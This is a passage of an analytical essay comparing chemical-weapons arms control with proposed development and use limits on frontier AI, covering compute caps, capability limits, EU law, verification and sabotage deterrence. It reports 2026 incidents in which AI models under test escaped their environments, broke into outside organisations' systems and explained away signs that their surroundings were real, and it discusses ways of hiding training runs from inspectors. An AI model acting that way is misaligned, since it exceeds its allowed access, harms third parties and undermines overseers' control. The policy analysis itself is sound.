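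### Novichok

While negotiating the ban, the Soviet Union was developing a new group of nerve agents, now usually called Novichok. Some of the work took place at Shikhani, where the German army had secretly tested gas in the 1920s. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked on the agents, revealed the programme in a Moscow newspaper in September 1992, the month negotiators reached final agreement on the Convention. The Russian authorities arrested him but dropped the case in 1994. According to Mirzayanov, one aim of the programme had been to find agents that the treaty's lists would not cover.

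Russia never declared the programme. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared. In March 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia with a Novichok agent. Both survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after coming into contact with a discarded bottle of the poison. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied responsibility.

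The treaty's definition had always covered Novichok agents, but members added them to the lists only in 2019. This mattered because routine inspections are organised around the lists. Outsiders had learned of the programme from a whistleblower, and the tiny amount of an agent that a state needs for murder is much easier to hide than a stockpile for war.

In February 2026 five European governments accused Russia of killing the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a toxin found in South American frogs. FDD (2026), a policy brief from a hawkish Washington think tank, argues that Russia has faced no meaningful penalty through the OPCW. In Ukraine, laboratories working for the OPCW have found the riot-control agent CS in samples from the front line. The Convention forbids the use of CS in war but allows police forces to keep it, and does not require members to accept regular inspections of their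 supplies.

### What Syria hid

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, weeks after the Ghouta attack, under pressure from the United States and Russia. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria declared, and other countries destroyed the chemicals removed from its territory in 2014. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) notes that President Bashar al-Assad's forces nevertheless kept using chemical weapons.

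The inspectors doubted Syria's declaration from the start and never accepted it as complete. Since 2014 they have raised 26 problems with it, and by May 2026 they had resolved only seven. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025), Arias said that Assad's government had "continuously but unsuccessfully" tried to mislead them. But while Assad ruled, they could not find what he had hidden or stop him from using it.

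Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that in May they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. More than 100 locations beyond the 26 that Syria had declared may have been connected with chemical weapons, and inspectors had visited just over 20. At a site near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after the Syrian authorities had reported them.

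The National's *Syria finds remnants of Assad's chemical weapons* (2026) reports that Syria says it found more than 70 rockets and bombs, along with ingredients for sarin. Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta. This was far less than a wartime stockpile, but enough for several attacks on civilians. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Flatoff's magazine that he did not expect to ever have a completely accurate declaration.

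The members restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that in August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs.

A lack of money may now slow the OPCW's work. On 23 November its new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that the organisation was missing a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, attributes most of the shortfall to unpaid American contributions. Dallafior planned to pause operations in December, and the OPCW may have to suspend the destruction of weapons in Syria.

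## Which limits on frontier AI apply to development, and which to use?

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Lamberth and Scharre, sorts arms control agreements by the stage they restrict, from access to a technology to its use in war. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts access to the underlying technology. The ban on anti-personnel mines leaves the technology available but forbids states to develop, produce or store the weapon. New START, the US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, allowed production but capped the number of nuclear warheads. Other agreements, including the Geneva Protocol, restrict only use in war.

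Lamberth and Scharre conclude from gas and similar cases that a complete ban holds better in wartime than a rule allowing a weapon in some circumstances. They think states comply mainly because they fear retaliation in kind, and that a treaty's legal status matters little. They cite James Morrow, who studied 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991 and found that "Unilateral restraint is rare". They also note that states have largely given up gas but kept nuclear weapons, though these are far more terrible, because they are worth more to states. The wartime record supports most of this, though fear of retaliation explains the early campaigns less well than the later ones.

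Lamberth and Scharre doubt, as they did in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), that any limit on AI could be as clear as "no gas". AI is a general-purpose technology, and a promise not to use it in war would resemble a nineteenth-century promise to fight without industry. They therefore favour limits on particular military uses. For the most capable models, they think controls on computing are most effective at the training stage, because training takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, while running the finished model takes far fewer. (Large teams of AI agents have since increased the computing needed to run models.) A finished model can also be stolen or leaked, as Meta's LLaMA was leaked.

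### Limits on training and chips

The strictest development limit under discussion is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty published in 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and set a lower cap on further training of existing models. Inspectors would monitor large groups of chips.

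People could go on using today's models. The draft is thus close to the reverse of the Geneva Protocol.

A fixed cap on training compute weakens as methods improve. Lamberth and Scharre cite research showing that the compute needed for a given score on an image-recognition test halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. If language models improved at that rate, the requirement would halve four times in three years, and a developer could do with 10²⁴ operations what had previously taken 1.6 × 10²⁵. MIRI's draft tries to prevent this by also banning research that would bring superintelligence closer, including research on more efficient training. The draft is therefore much broader than a limit on large computers, and would restrict what scientists may study.

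The level of the cap matters as much as its existence. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said that people tend to overestimate the compute behind its models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report, he said that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far less. These included models that had advanced the frontier. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A cap at that level would have allowed most of that year's Claude models, but MIRI's cap is a hundred times lower.

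Chip export controls apply earlier, at the stage of access. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, including chips made abroad with American equipment, and it has revised the rules several times since. Lamberth and Scharre think such controls can work even if some chips get through, because a developer needs so many. They also warn that the controls give companies that want to sell to China a reason to design equipment without American technology.

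These chip controls restrict who can develop frontier AI, but not what those with enough chips may build. They are meant to make access unequal, and the prospect of unequal access helped defeat the proposed ban on gas exports in 1925.

### Limits on capability

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed limiting how capable models become, regardless of how much compute is used to train them. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the first version, in which Jakub Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

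A week later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for continuing to build more capable AI while setting limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. As Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

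Their suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text (lower is better). During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word or piece that came next, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right answer a probability of one in eight would have a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words.

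Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most basic is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from rewards to solve problems and write code.

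凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's examples, all OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit set between those two losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Kaplan also argued that a company could easily avoid the limit by making its loss look worse without weakening the model. The remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models behave in ways people did not intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, picks out a related point from the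 reply, that companies held at a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train.

These objections are serious, but they count only against using loss by itself. Pachocki had suggested combining it with other measurements, and Kaplan proposes tracking three more: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Adding measures would make the limit harder to evade but also harder to state, and the two companies would have to agree on how to weigh four or more figures. Lamberth and Scharre think simplicity helped the rule against gas, and this limit would be much less simple.

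Another approach is to limit the effort that goes into making models more capable. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) suggest restricting the compute that companies spend on this, by law or through voluntary commitments. This requires deciding which work counts. Counting everything an AI company does would be simplest, but they want to leave room for safety research and for serving customers. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as improving capabilities than miss work that does improve them. The League of Nations' experts faced a similar problem in 1932, when they tried to separate chemicals for war from chemicals for industry.

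A harsher idea would use threats to limit development. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a 2025 proposal in which states would sabotage any rival that made an aggressive bid for dominance in AI. In the Second World War, Churchill and Roosevelt threatened to retaliate for the use of gas, not its manufacture. Under the 2025 proposal, building a system could be enough to provoke an attack, so a mistaken report about a rival's project would be much more dangerous.

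### Limits on use

The clearest use limits in force are the bans in the European Union's AI Act, which began to apply in February 2025. They cover AI systems that manipulate people in ways likely to cause them significant harm, systems that score people on their social behaviour and lead to unjustified treatment, and most systems that infer emotions at work or school. The Act bans selling these systems for the forbidden purposes as well as using them. Companies can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

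Several of the Act's prohibitions have exceptions. Police may sometimes use live facial recognition in public, for example to search for a missing person. Lamberth and Scharre would expect rules with exceptions to break down in war, but the Act operates in peacetime, when courts and regulators can settle doubtful cases. It also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not restrict the uses most like gas warfare.

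Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, at United Nations meetings in Geneva since 2014. In 2019 they adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles. Many proposals would require some human control over how such weapons are used, and some would also ban the development of certain types. The talks take place under the treaty that bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. Lamberth and Scharre consider that ban a success and think it helped that the wording depends on what a laser is designed to do, not on technical details that may change. Compliance with a similar ban on AI weapons would be harder to check, because an army could change what a weapon does by updating its software after inspectors had left.

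The narrowest limits concern nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human involved in decisions to use these weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of such decisions. These political promises cover the decision but not the information used to make it. Fujimoto and Benz describe American plans to connect nuclear command systems to a wider military network in which AI helps sort and analyse information for commanders. An officer could therefore make the final decision, as promised, while relying heavily on an AI system's account of events.

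Another country would also find it hard to detect a breach. Lamberth and Scharre note that an adversary probably could not observe AI's role in nuclear command. A large gas attack, by contrast, would have been obvious to its victims.

None of these use limits depends on how capable a model is. Someone can break the EU's rules with a small facial recognition system, and an old-fashioned computer program could launch a missile. The limits apply to frontier AI only when someone puts it to one of the listed uses, so they leave developers free to build models of any capability.

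### Rules that cover both stages

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models are harder to classify as limits on development or on use. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The risks it must assess include those from the model's development as well as from its sale and use.

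Under the EU AI Act, a model's development triggers the duties, but the main restriction falls on its release. The Act does not cap training, and it exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The Commission's strongest powers also concern the market, where it can require a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Developers who want to sell in Europe still have to prepare during training, so the duties can influence how they build a model.

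The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers both development and use more directly. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, set up an internal team to check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor, and have independent board members oversee all three. They should also ensure that their models do not break into computer systems in unintended ways, as several had done during tests.

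None of the four layers sets a capability level at which training must stop. The accord created no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". That is a little dismissive of the outside audits, which could find problems a company would rather ignore. But an auditor can only check whether the company's controls work, and the accord lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable.

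### Do most limits target development?

The table sorts the measures by the stage they apply to.

| Measure | Stage | Legal force | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip export controls | Access | Binding US law | A chip's performance and destination |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Development | Proposal for a treaty | Training above 10²⁴ operations; some kinds of research |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Development | Proposal for shared industry rules | Capability relative to people, with perplexity as one measure; no level set |
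| Westover and Sheffield's limit | Development | Proposal for a law or voluntary commitments | Compute spent on making models more capable |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Development and release | Binding EU law | Stricter duties above 10²⁵ training operations |
| White House accord | Development and deployment | Voluntary | Training or deploying a frontier model |
| EU prohibited practices | Sale and use | Binding EU law | A forbidden purpose or effect |
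| Autonomous weapons talks | Mainly use | Non-binding principles | A weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself |
| Human control over nuclear launch | Use | Political pledges | A decision to use nuclear weapons |

The claim that most limits target development is true of proposals for frontier AI, but not of the rules now in force. All three proposals aimed at the most capable models would restrict development. None of the binding rules in the table bars a company that already has the chips from training a more capable model. Export controls restrict access to chips, and EU law restricts what companies sell and how people use it.

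The table is a selection, so its proportions are only a rough guide. It also combines two kinds of measure. Caps and bans limit what someone may do, whereas the accord and most of the EU's duties on general-purpose models require developers to take precautions in their work. If only caps and bans count as limits, the contrast between development and use is even sharper, because developers currently face no binding cap on how capable their models may become.

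### Building a model and restricting its release

Developers already practise something like the wartime pattern. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with markedly improved hacking ability. It withheld the model from the public but gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software before attackers exploited them. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that June and found a real advance in exploiting software flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was less clear.

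Anthropic developed a dangerous capability freely and then restricted its use, as happened with gas. But the restriction was partial from the start, because the selected organisations were meant to use the model. It was also brief, whereas the rule against gas had to hold for nearly six years of war in Europe. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The short restriction may still have been reasonable, since it gave defenders a head start of about two months.

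Anthropic also made its decision alone, whereas the promises of 1939 were mutual and conditional. No other company had to do the same, and Anthropic remained free to change its mind.

A company also has no good equivalent of retaliation in kind. If a rival releases a dangerous model, Anthropic can release one too, but this mainly takes customers from the rival and leaves the public facing two dangerous models. Governments had a reason not to use gas first, because a gas war might follow. Competition instead gives companies a reason to follow the first to release.

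OpenAI's experience shows that a company can lose ground by acting alone. The company says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment, and did so "at a real competitive cost". Altman and Brockman cite this to argue for shared rules, so that cautious companies do not fall behind. The argument is fair, but it also serves OpenAI's interest in slowing its rivals. Competitors that agree to hold back their products may face antitrust challenges, which governments making a treaty do not.

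The comparison with unused gas is weakest for internal deployment, a developer's use of a model within its own organisation. Kaplan's figures in December included three Anthropic models, from August, September and November, that the company had not released. Pachocki had also published a figure for an unreleased OpenAI model. Every model goes through a period before release, so the existence of these models does not show restraint, and an unreleased model can still be in use inside the company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that AI systems increasingly help to build their own successors.

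An AI model that the public cannot use may already be speeding up the development of a more capable one, whereas a stored gas shell did not help its owner design the next gas. Outsiders may not know that a model is being used this way. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk-assessment teams. They would report incidents and track how much of the research is done by AI, how well people oversee it and how the company divides its compute.

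## Would limits on use alone work for frontier AI?

A Geneva Protocol for frontier AI would let companies and governments train any model they liked, but they would promise not to use models in certain ways, such as to attack another country's power supply. A rule of this kind held between the great powers for nearly six years of war, partly because of conditions that the Protocol did not create. Gas could not reach an enemy until someone decided to use it, its victims could usually tell who had attacked them, and most armies did not much want it. Frontier AI meets these conditions less well.

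### Harm without a decision to use

Gas shells in a depot could not attack anyone by themselves. Making and storing gas did injure people, as at Dyhernfurth and Bari, but only people nearby.

In 2026 several AI models that were still being tested broke into the systems of outside organisations. The most serious known case involved Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. In July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models in an internal test of hacking ability had escaped from their closed environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI described these events as "dangerous actions that no human directed". The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents had already reached the internet without permission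 in May, while the company was training a group of new research models.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes intrusions into three organisations. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The company later found a fourth case. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini model also entered three companies' systems during tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* states that agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, though investigators found no resulting harm.

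These cases are limited evidence. The testers had told the models to break into something, usually with the normal safeguards off, so the tests resembled field trials of a weapon. Serious trouble was also rare, appearing in six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review.

A promise not to attack anyone would not have prevented the incidents, because nobody at these companies had decided to attack Hugging Face or the others. If testing counts as a kind of use, a use limit could require sealed test environments. That would probably help, since Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented its incidents. But such a rule would regulate laboratories, as development limits do.

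Anthropic at first thought its incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures. In September it revised this judgement, concluding that the models had been reckless and had explained away signs that their surroundings were real. In the case that worried the company most, researchers replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model still took offensive actions, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

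Developing a model can also lead to harm through theft, even if the developer never uses it. Stealing a gas shell gives a thief one shell, whereas a thief who copies a trained model can run it on as many computers as are available and adapt it cheaply for a new purpose. Others may also build an equivalent model and give it away. Lamberth and Scharre note that open versions of two leading models of the early 2020s, GPT-3 and DALL·E, appeared after 14 and 15 months. A use limit among a few governments could therefore lose much of its value within a couple of years, because people who never agreed to it would have gained the same capability.

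A use limit could also cover what developers do with their own models, for example by banning AI research without human involvement. Rules like this would deal with internal deployment better than other use limits, but outsiders could check them only by looking inside the company's computing sites. Checking limits on development would require much the same access.

### Knowing who attacked

Victims of a large gas attack could usually identify the army responsible because it was close by. After the July intrusion, by contrast, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent was responsible but not which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The agents had gained access to Hugging Face's systems by 11 July, and OpenAI connected its models to the intrusion on 20 July, a day after an internal security alert.

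Other victims, including the two organisations that Anthropic could reach, had detected nothing. Anthropic's fourth case dated from January but came to light only in August. The Gemini intrusions happened in May and became public in September, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026).

These intrusions were small. An attack that shut down a power grid would be obvious, but identifying the attacker could still be difficult. OpenAI and Anthropic traced the intrusions through their own records and then told the victims, but a government that had ordered an attack would not trace it or tell the victims.

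Accidents would also be harder to recognise as accidents. After the mustard gas explosion at Jasło in 1939, German officers could examine the scene and judge the enemy's intentions. If a model being tested in one country entered a rival's military network, the rival would have to rely mainly on the developer's word that nobody had intended it. OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated their incident together, but rival armed forces would be unlikely to do the same.

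### Retaliation and reluctance

Threats of retaliation may deter the largest deliberate attacks, though they cannot deter accidents. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that American generals have suggested they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure with nuclear weapons. No cyberattack has taken down the US power grid. Rivals may have had other reasons not to attack it, but the example suggests that existing threats of retaliation could support a ban on the most destructive uses of AI.

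For most other harmful uses, retaliation in kind is a weak threat. A government that uses AI to watch or manipulate its own citizens has no reason to fear that they will do the same to it. Weak states would also be vulnerable, as Ethiopia and China were to gas attacks.

The wartime comparison fails most clearly on armies' reluctance to use gas. Many officers saw it as a nuisance that slowed an advance and offered little that explosives did not. Lamberth and Scharre report that many armed forces see AI as a technology that could transform war, though both writers suspect that spending lags behind the talk. Fujimoto and Benz describe partnerships between defence contractors and leading AI companies to build military applications on frontier models. Commercial demand adds to the pressure, because the same model may both help an army and earn its developer money. An army in 1940 could neglect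 gas without much fear of losing a war as a result, but few governments would feel as safe neglecting AI.

Officers may be more reluctant to use AI for some purposes than for others. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment in which Rivera and colleagues had five language models play national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. Newer models may behave differently, but findings like these give officers their own reason to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

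### What inspectors could measure

Limits on development would be easier to check for AI than they were for gas, because large training runs leave physical traces. The League of Nations' experts thought inspectors would have to watch practically the whole chemical industry. Frontier AI depends on specialised chips from a very concentrated industry. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced chips, that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them, and that three firms supply the fast memory. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered site.

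These traces do not show whether a model is dangerous. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) says that banning dangerous AI directly would be ideal, but that people understand the dangers too poorly to do so. It therefore proposes looking for large training runs instead. Fujimoto and Benz make a related comparison with nuclear inspectors, who could tell apart two Soviet missiles that looked identical by measuring neutrons. No comparable instrument can establish what harm an AI model might do.

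Detecting the training itself looks more promising. In a typical large run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so power use rises and falls with each step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that looks for this rhythm in readings from a meter outside the operator's control, and tracks it as it speeds up or slows down.

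In the simulations, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that nobody was trying to hide, with false alarms 1 per cent of the time. Of the eight ways of hiding a run that were tested, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the method, and then only for short periods. It concealed training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still detected at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small-scale training experiments, hiding a run also took between about two and nearly four times as much computing to reach the same result.

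These are good results for a simple meter, but Kimpson and colleagues tested it on simulated power data, not at a working data centre. Other computing work with a similar rhythm of power use could set off a false alarm, and the method assumes that the chips work in step.

A single check would not be enough. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six largely independent ones: security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think cheats could probably get around the first three until researchers improve them substantially. The methods that rely on people could start sooner, but their value depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal those people are. A whistleblower exposed the Soviet Novichok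 programme, but only after it had been running for years.

### Small and hidden sites

A meter is useful only at a site inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten consider how small a data centre would have to be to escape outsiders' notice. They measure size in H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip. The training times in the table are rough estimates that assume each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

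| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | What an observer could see | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 290 days | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment unusually large for the building | 3 days | 290 days |
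| 100,000 | 100 MW | Cooling equipment on a far larger scale | 7 hours | 29 days |

Satellites can usually find sites of 10,000 chips or more if nobody tries to hide them. In one study of satellite images, a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones.

A stricter cap on training is harder to enforce. A site with 1,000 hidden chips could exceed MIRI's proposed cap of 10²⁴ operations in a month. The same site would need eight years to exceed a cap of 10²⁶, so breaking that cap sooner would take a larger site, which would be much easier to find. But according to Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set their caps even higher, at 10²⁷. A cap that satellites could help to enforce might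 therefore fail to restrict much of today's frontier AI. MIRI's draft is meant to avoid this problem by requiring monitoring of groups of chips as small as 16 H100s, which means finding nearly all existing chips when the agreement begins.

Accounting for every AI chip would be difficult. Of the 20.2 million produced worldwide, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to account for most of the rest, but perhaps a million would remain untraced. They cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips.

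*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could hide 100,000 chips under the sea, but at great cost and after long delays, mainly because the equipment needs so much hands-on maintenance. Mines would be easier to work in, but Hendrycks and Khoja are more sceptical about underground sites because large data centres produce so much heat. Both views may be right, since a government that cared only about secrecy might accept a very inefficient site.

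Better algorithms will make detection harder, because each time a treaty lowers its cap to account for them, inspectors must find smaller sites. Training methods that need less communication between chips could also let a developer spread one run over many buildings. Inspectors can therefore verify limits on development most easily while frontier training still needs very large sites, and they may lose that ability later.

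### The case for limits on use

Countries would have to concede much less to accept limits on use than limits on development. To verify limits on development, a government would have to let foreigners inspect or monitor some of its most valuable computing sites. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power. Lamberth and Scharre, citing work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, describe a more general obstacle: information that reassures a rival may also help it attack.

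Use limits also preserve more of AI's benefits. Anyone who bans a training run gives up whatever the model could have done for medicine or science, as well as its value as a weapon. A ban on a specific attack barely affects people who never intended to carry it out.

Limits on use may also be all that rivals will accept. Baker and colleagues report that lawmakers in both the United States and China have backed away from stricter rules on AI, partly because each country fears falling behind the other. In Geneva in 1925, delegates agreed to ban the use of poison gas after failing to agree on limits to its trade. Lamberth and Scharre suggest starting with modest agreements, such as rules for how uncrewed warships behave near other vessels. Other crews could see a ship break these rules without examining its software.

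Limits on development cannot remove models that already exist, either. The models in the 2026 incidents could break into real systems, and a ban on training stronger ones would not change that. The options for existing models are limits on access, technical safeguards and limits on use.

Some useful rules would fall between the two kinds. Baker and colleagues give the example of states agreeing to deploy a powerful model widely only after tests show that its risks are manageable. This rule would not restrict training, and inspectors could check compliance partly through the many chips that wide deployment needs. It would not prevent an accident during the tests, and its value would depend on how well the tests predicted a model's behaviour. Anthropic says its testing before release gave no warning of misconduct as serious as that in the 2026 incidents.

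### Deterring development by sabotage

Governments that cannot agree on a development limit might try to impose one on each other by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI.

Their argument starts from the fear that a country that alone possessed superintelligence might quickly invent weapons that made even a nuclear-armed rival helpless. Rivals could not rely on its promise to be peaceful, so they would have a strong reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could begin with covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally strike data centres physically. The clearest trigger would be what the proposal calls an "intelligence recursion", in which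 AI systems develop their successors without people. Hendrycks and Khoja say threats of sabotage would be safer if governments explained in advance what would provoke them, kept talking, and let each other verify what they were building.

MAIM relies on pre-emption, although its name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and argue that MAIM does not need retaliation or even proof of who carried out the sabotage.

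Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter countries. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a country that stops its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to escape. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow the country by forcing it to spend heavily on protection, and might steer it towards less dangerous methods.

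Another dispute is whether rivals would have time to react. David Abecassis argues that they might not, because fully automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also criticises the comparison with nuclear deterrence. He and Oscar Delaney question whether one country could gain a decisive lead when the United States and China are probably only months apart.

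MAIM also depends on weak security. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that a sabotage regime is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and disrupt it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most laboratories as "remarkably lax" and regard this as an advantage for deterrence. But lax security also lets thieves copy models. A company that protected its models properly against criminals would probably make them harder for a rival government to sabotage.

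MIRI's *Refining MAIM* lists as a key assumption that outsiders can monitor AI progress well enough to stop it at the right point. The wartime record is a further reason for caution about this. Overestimates of enemy gas stocks usually encouraged restraint, but if governments had threatened to attack any country that built up a dangerous stock, the same overestimates would have given them reasons to attack. The Allies also could not have threatened Dyhernfurth, because they did not know that it made tabun.

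Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information raises the risk of war, but argue that any race to superintelligence would create this risk, with or without their proposal. They are partly right, since governments may consider sabotage whatever anyone recommends, and agreed warnings could make it less chaotic. But a public doctrine could make governments quicker to use force when the evidence is doubtful.

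### Breakout in a major war

In a major war, each side would have strong reasons to leave any agreement that held it back. The record of gas shows that a limit on use can survive such a war. Limits on development have no comparable record. Hitler repudiated the Versailles ban four years before the war began, and Lamberth and Scharre point out that the elaborate US-Soviet arms treaties restricted only what the two countries built in peacetime.

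Breakout could be much faster with AI than with gas. Dyhernfurth took about two and a half years to build, and German planners allowed nearly two years for the sarin factory at Falkenhagen. The United States had little mustard gas in May 1942 and did not have a large stock of gas bombs in Britain until the end of 1943. Plants with spare capacity could increase production sooner, but armies still had to fill the weapons and move them.

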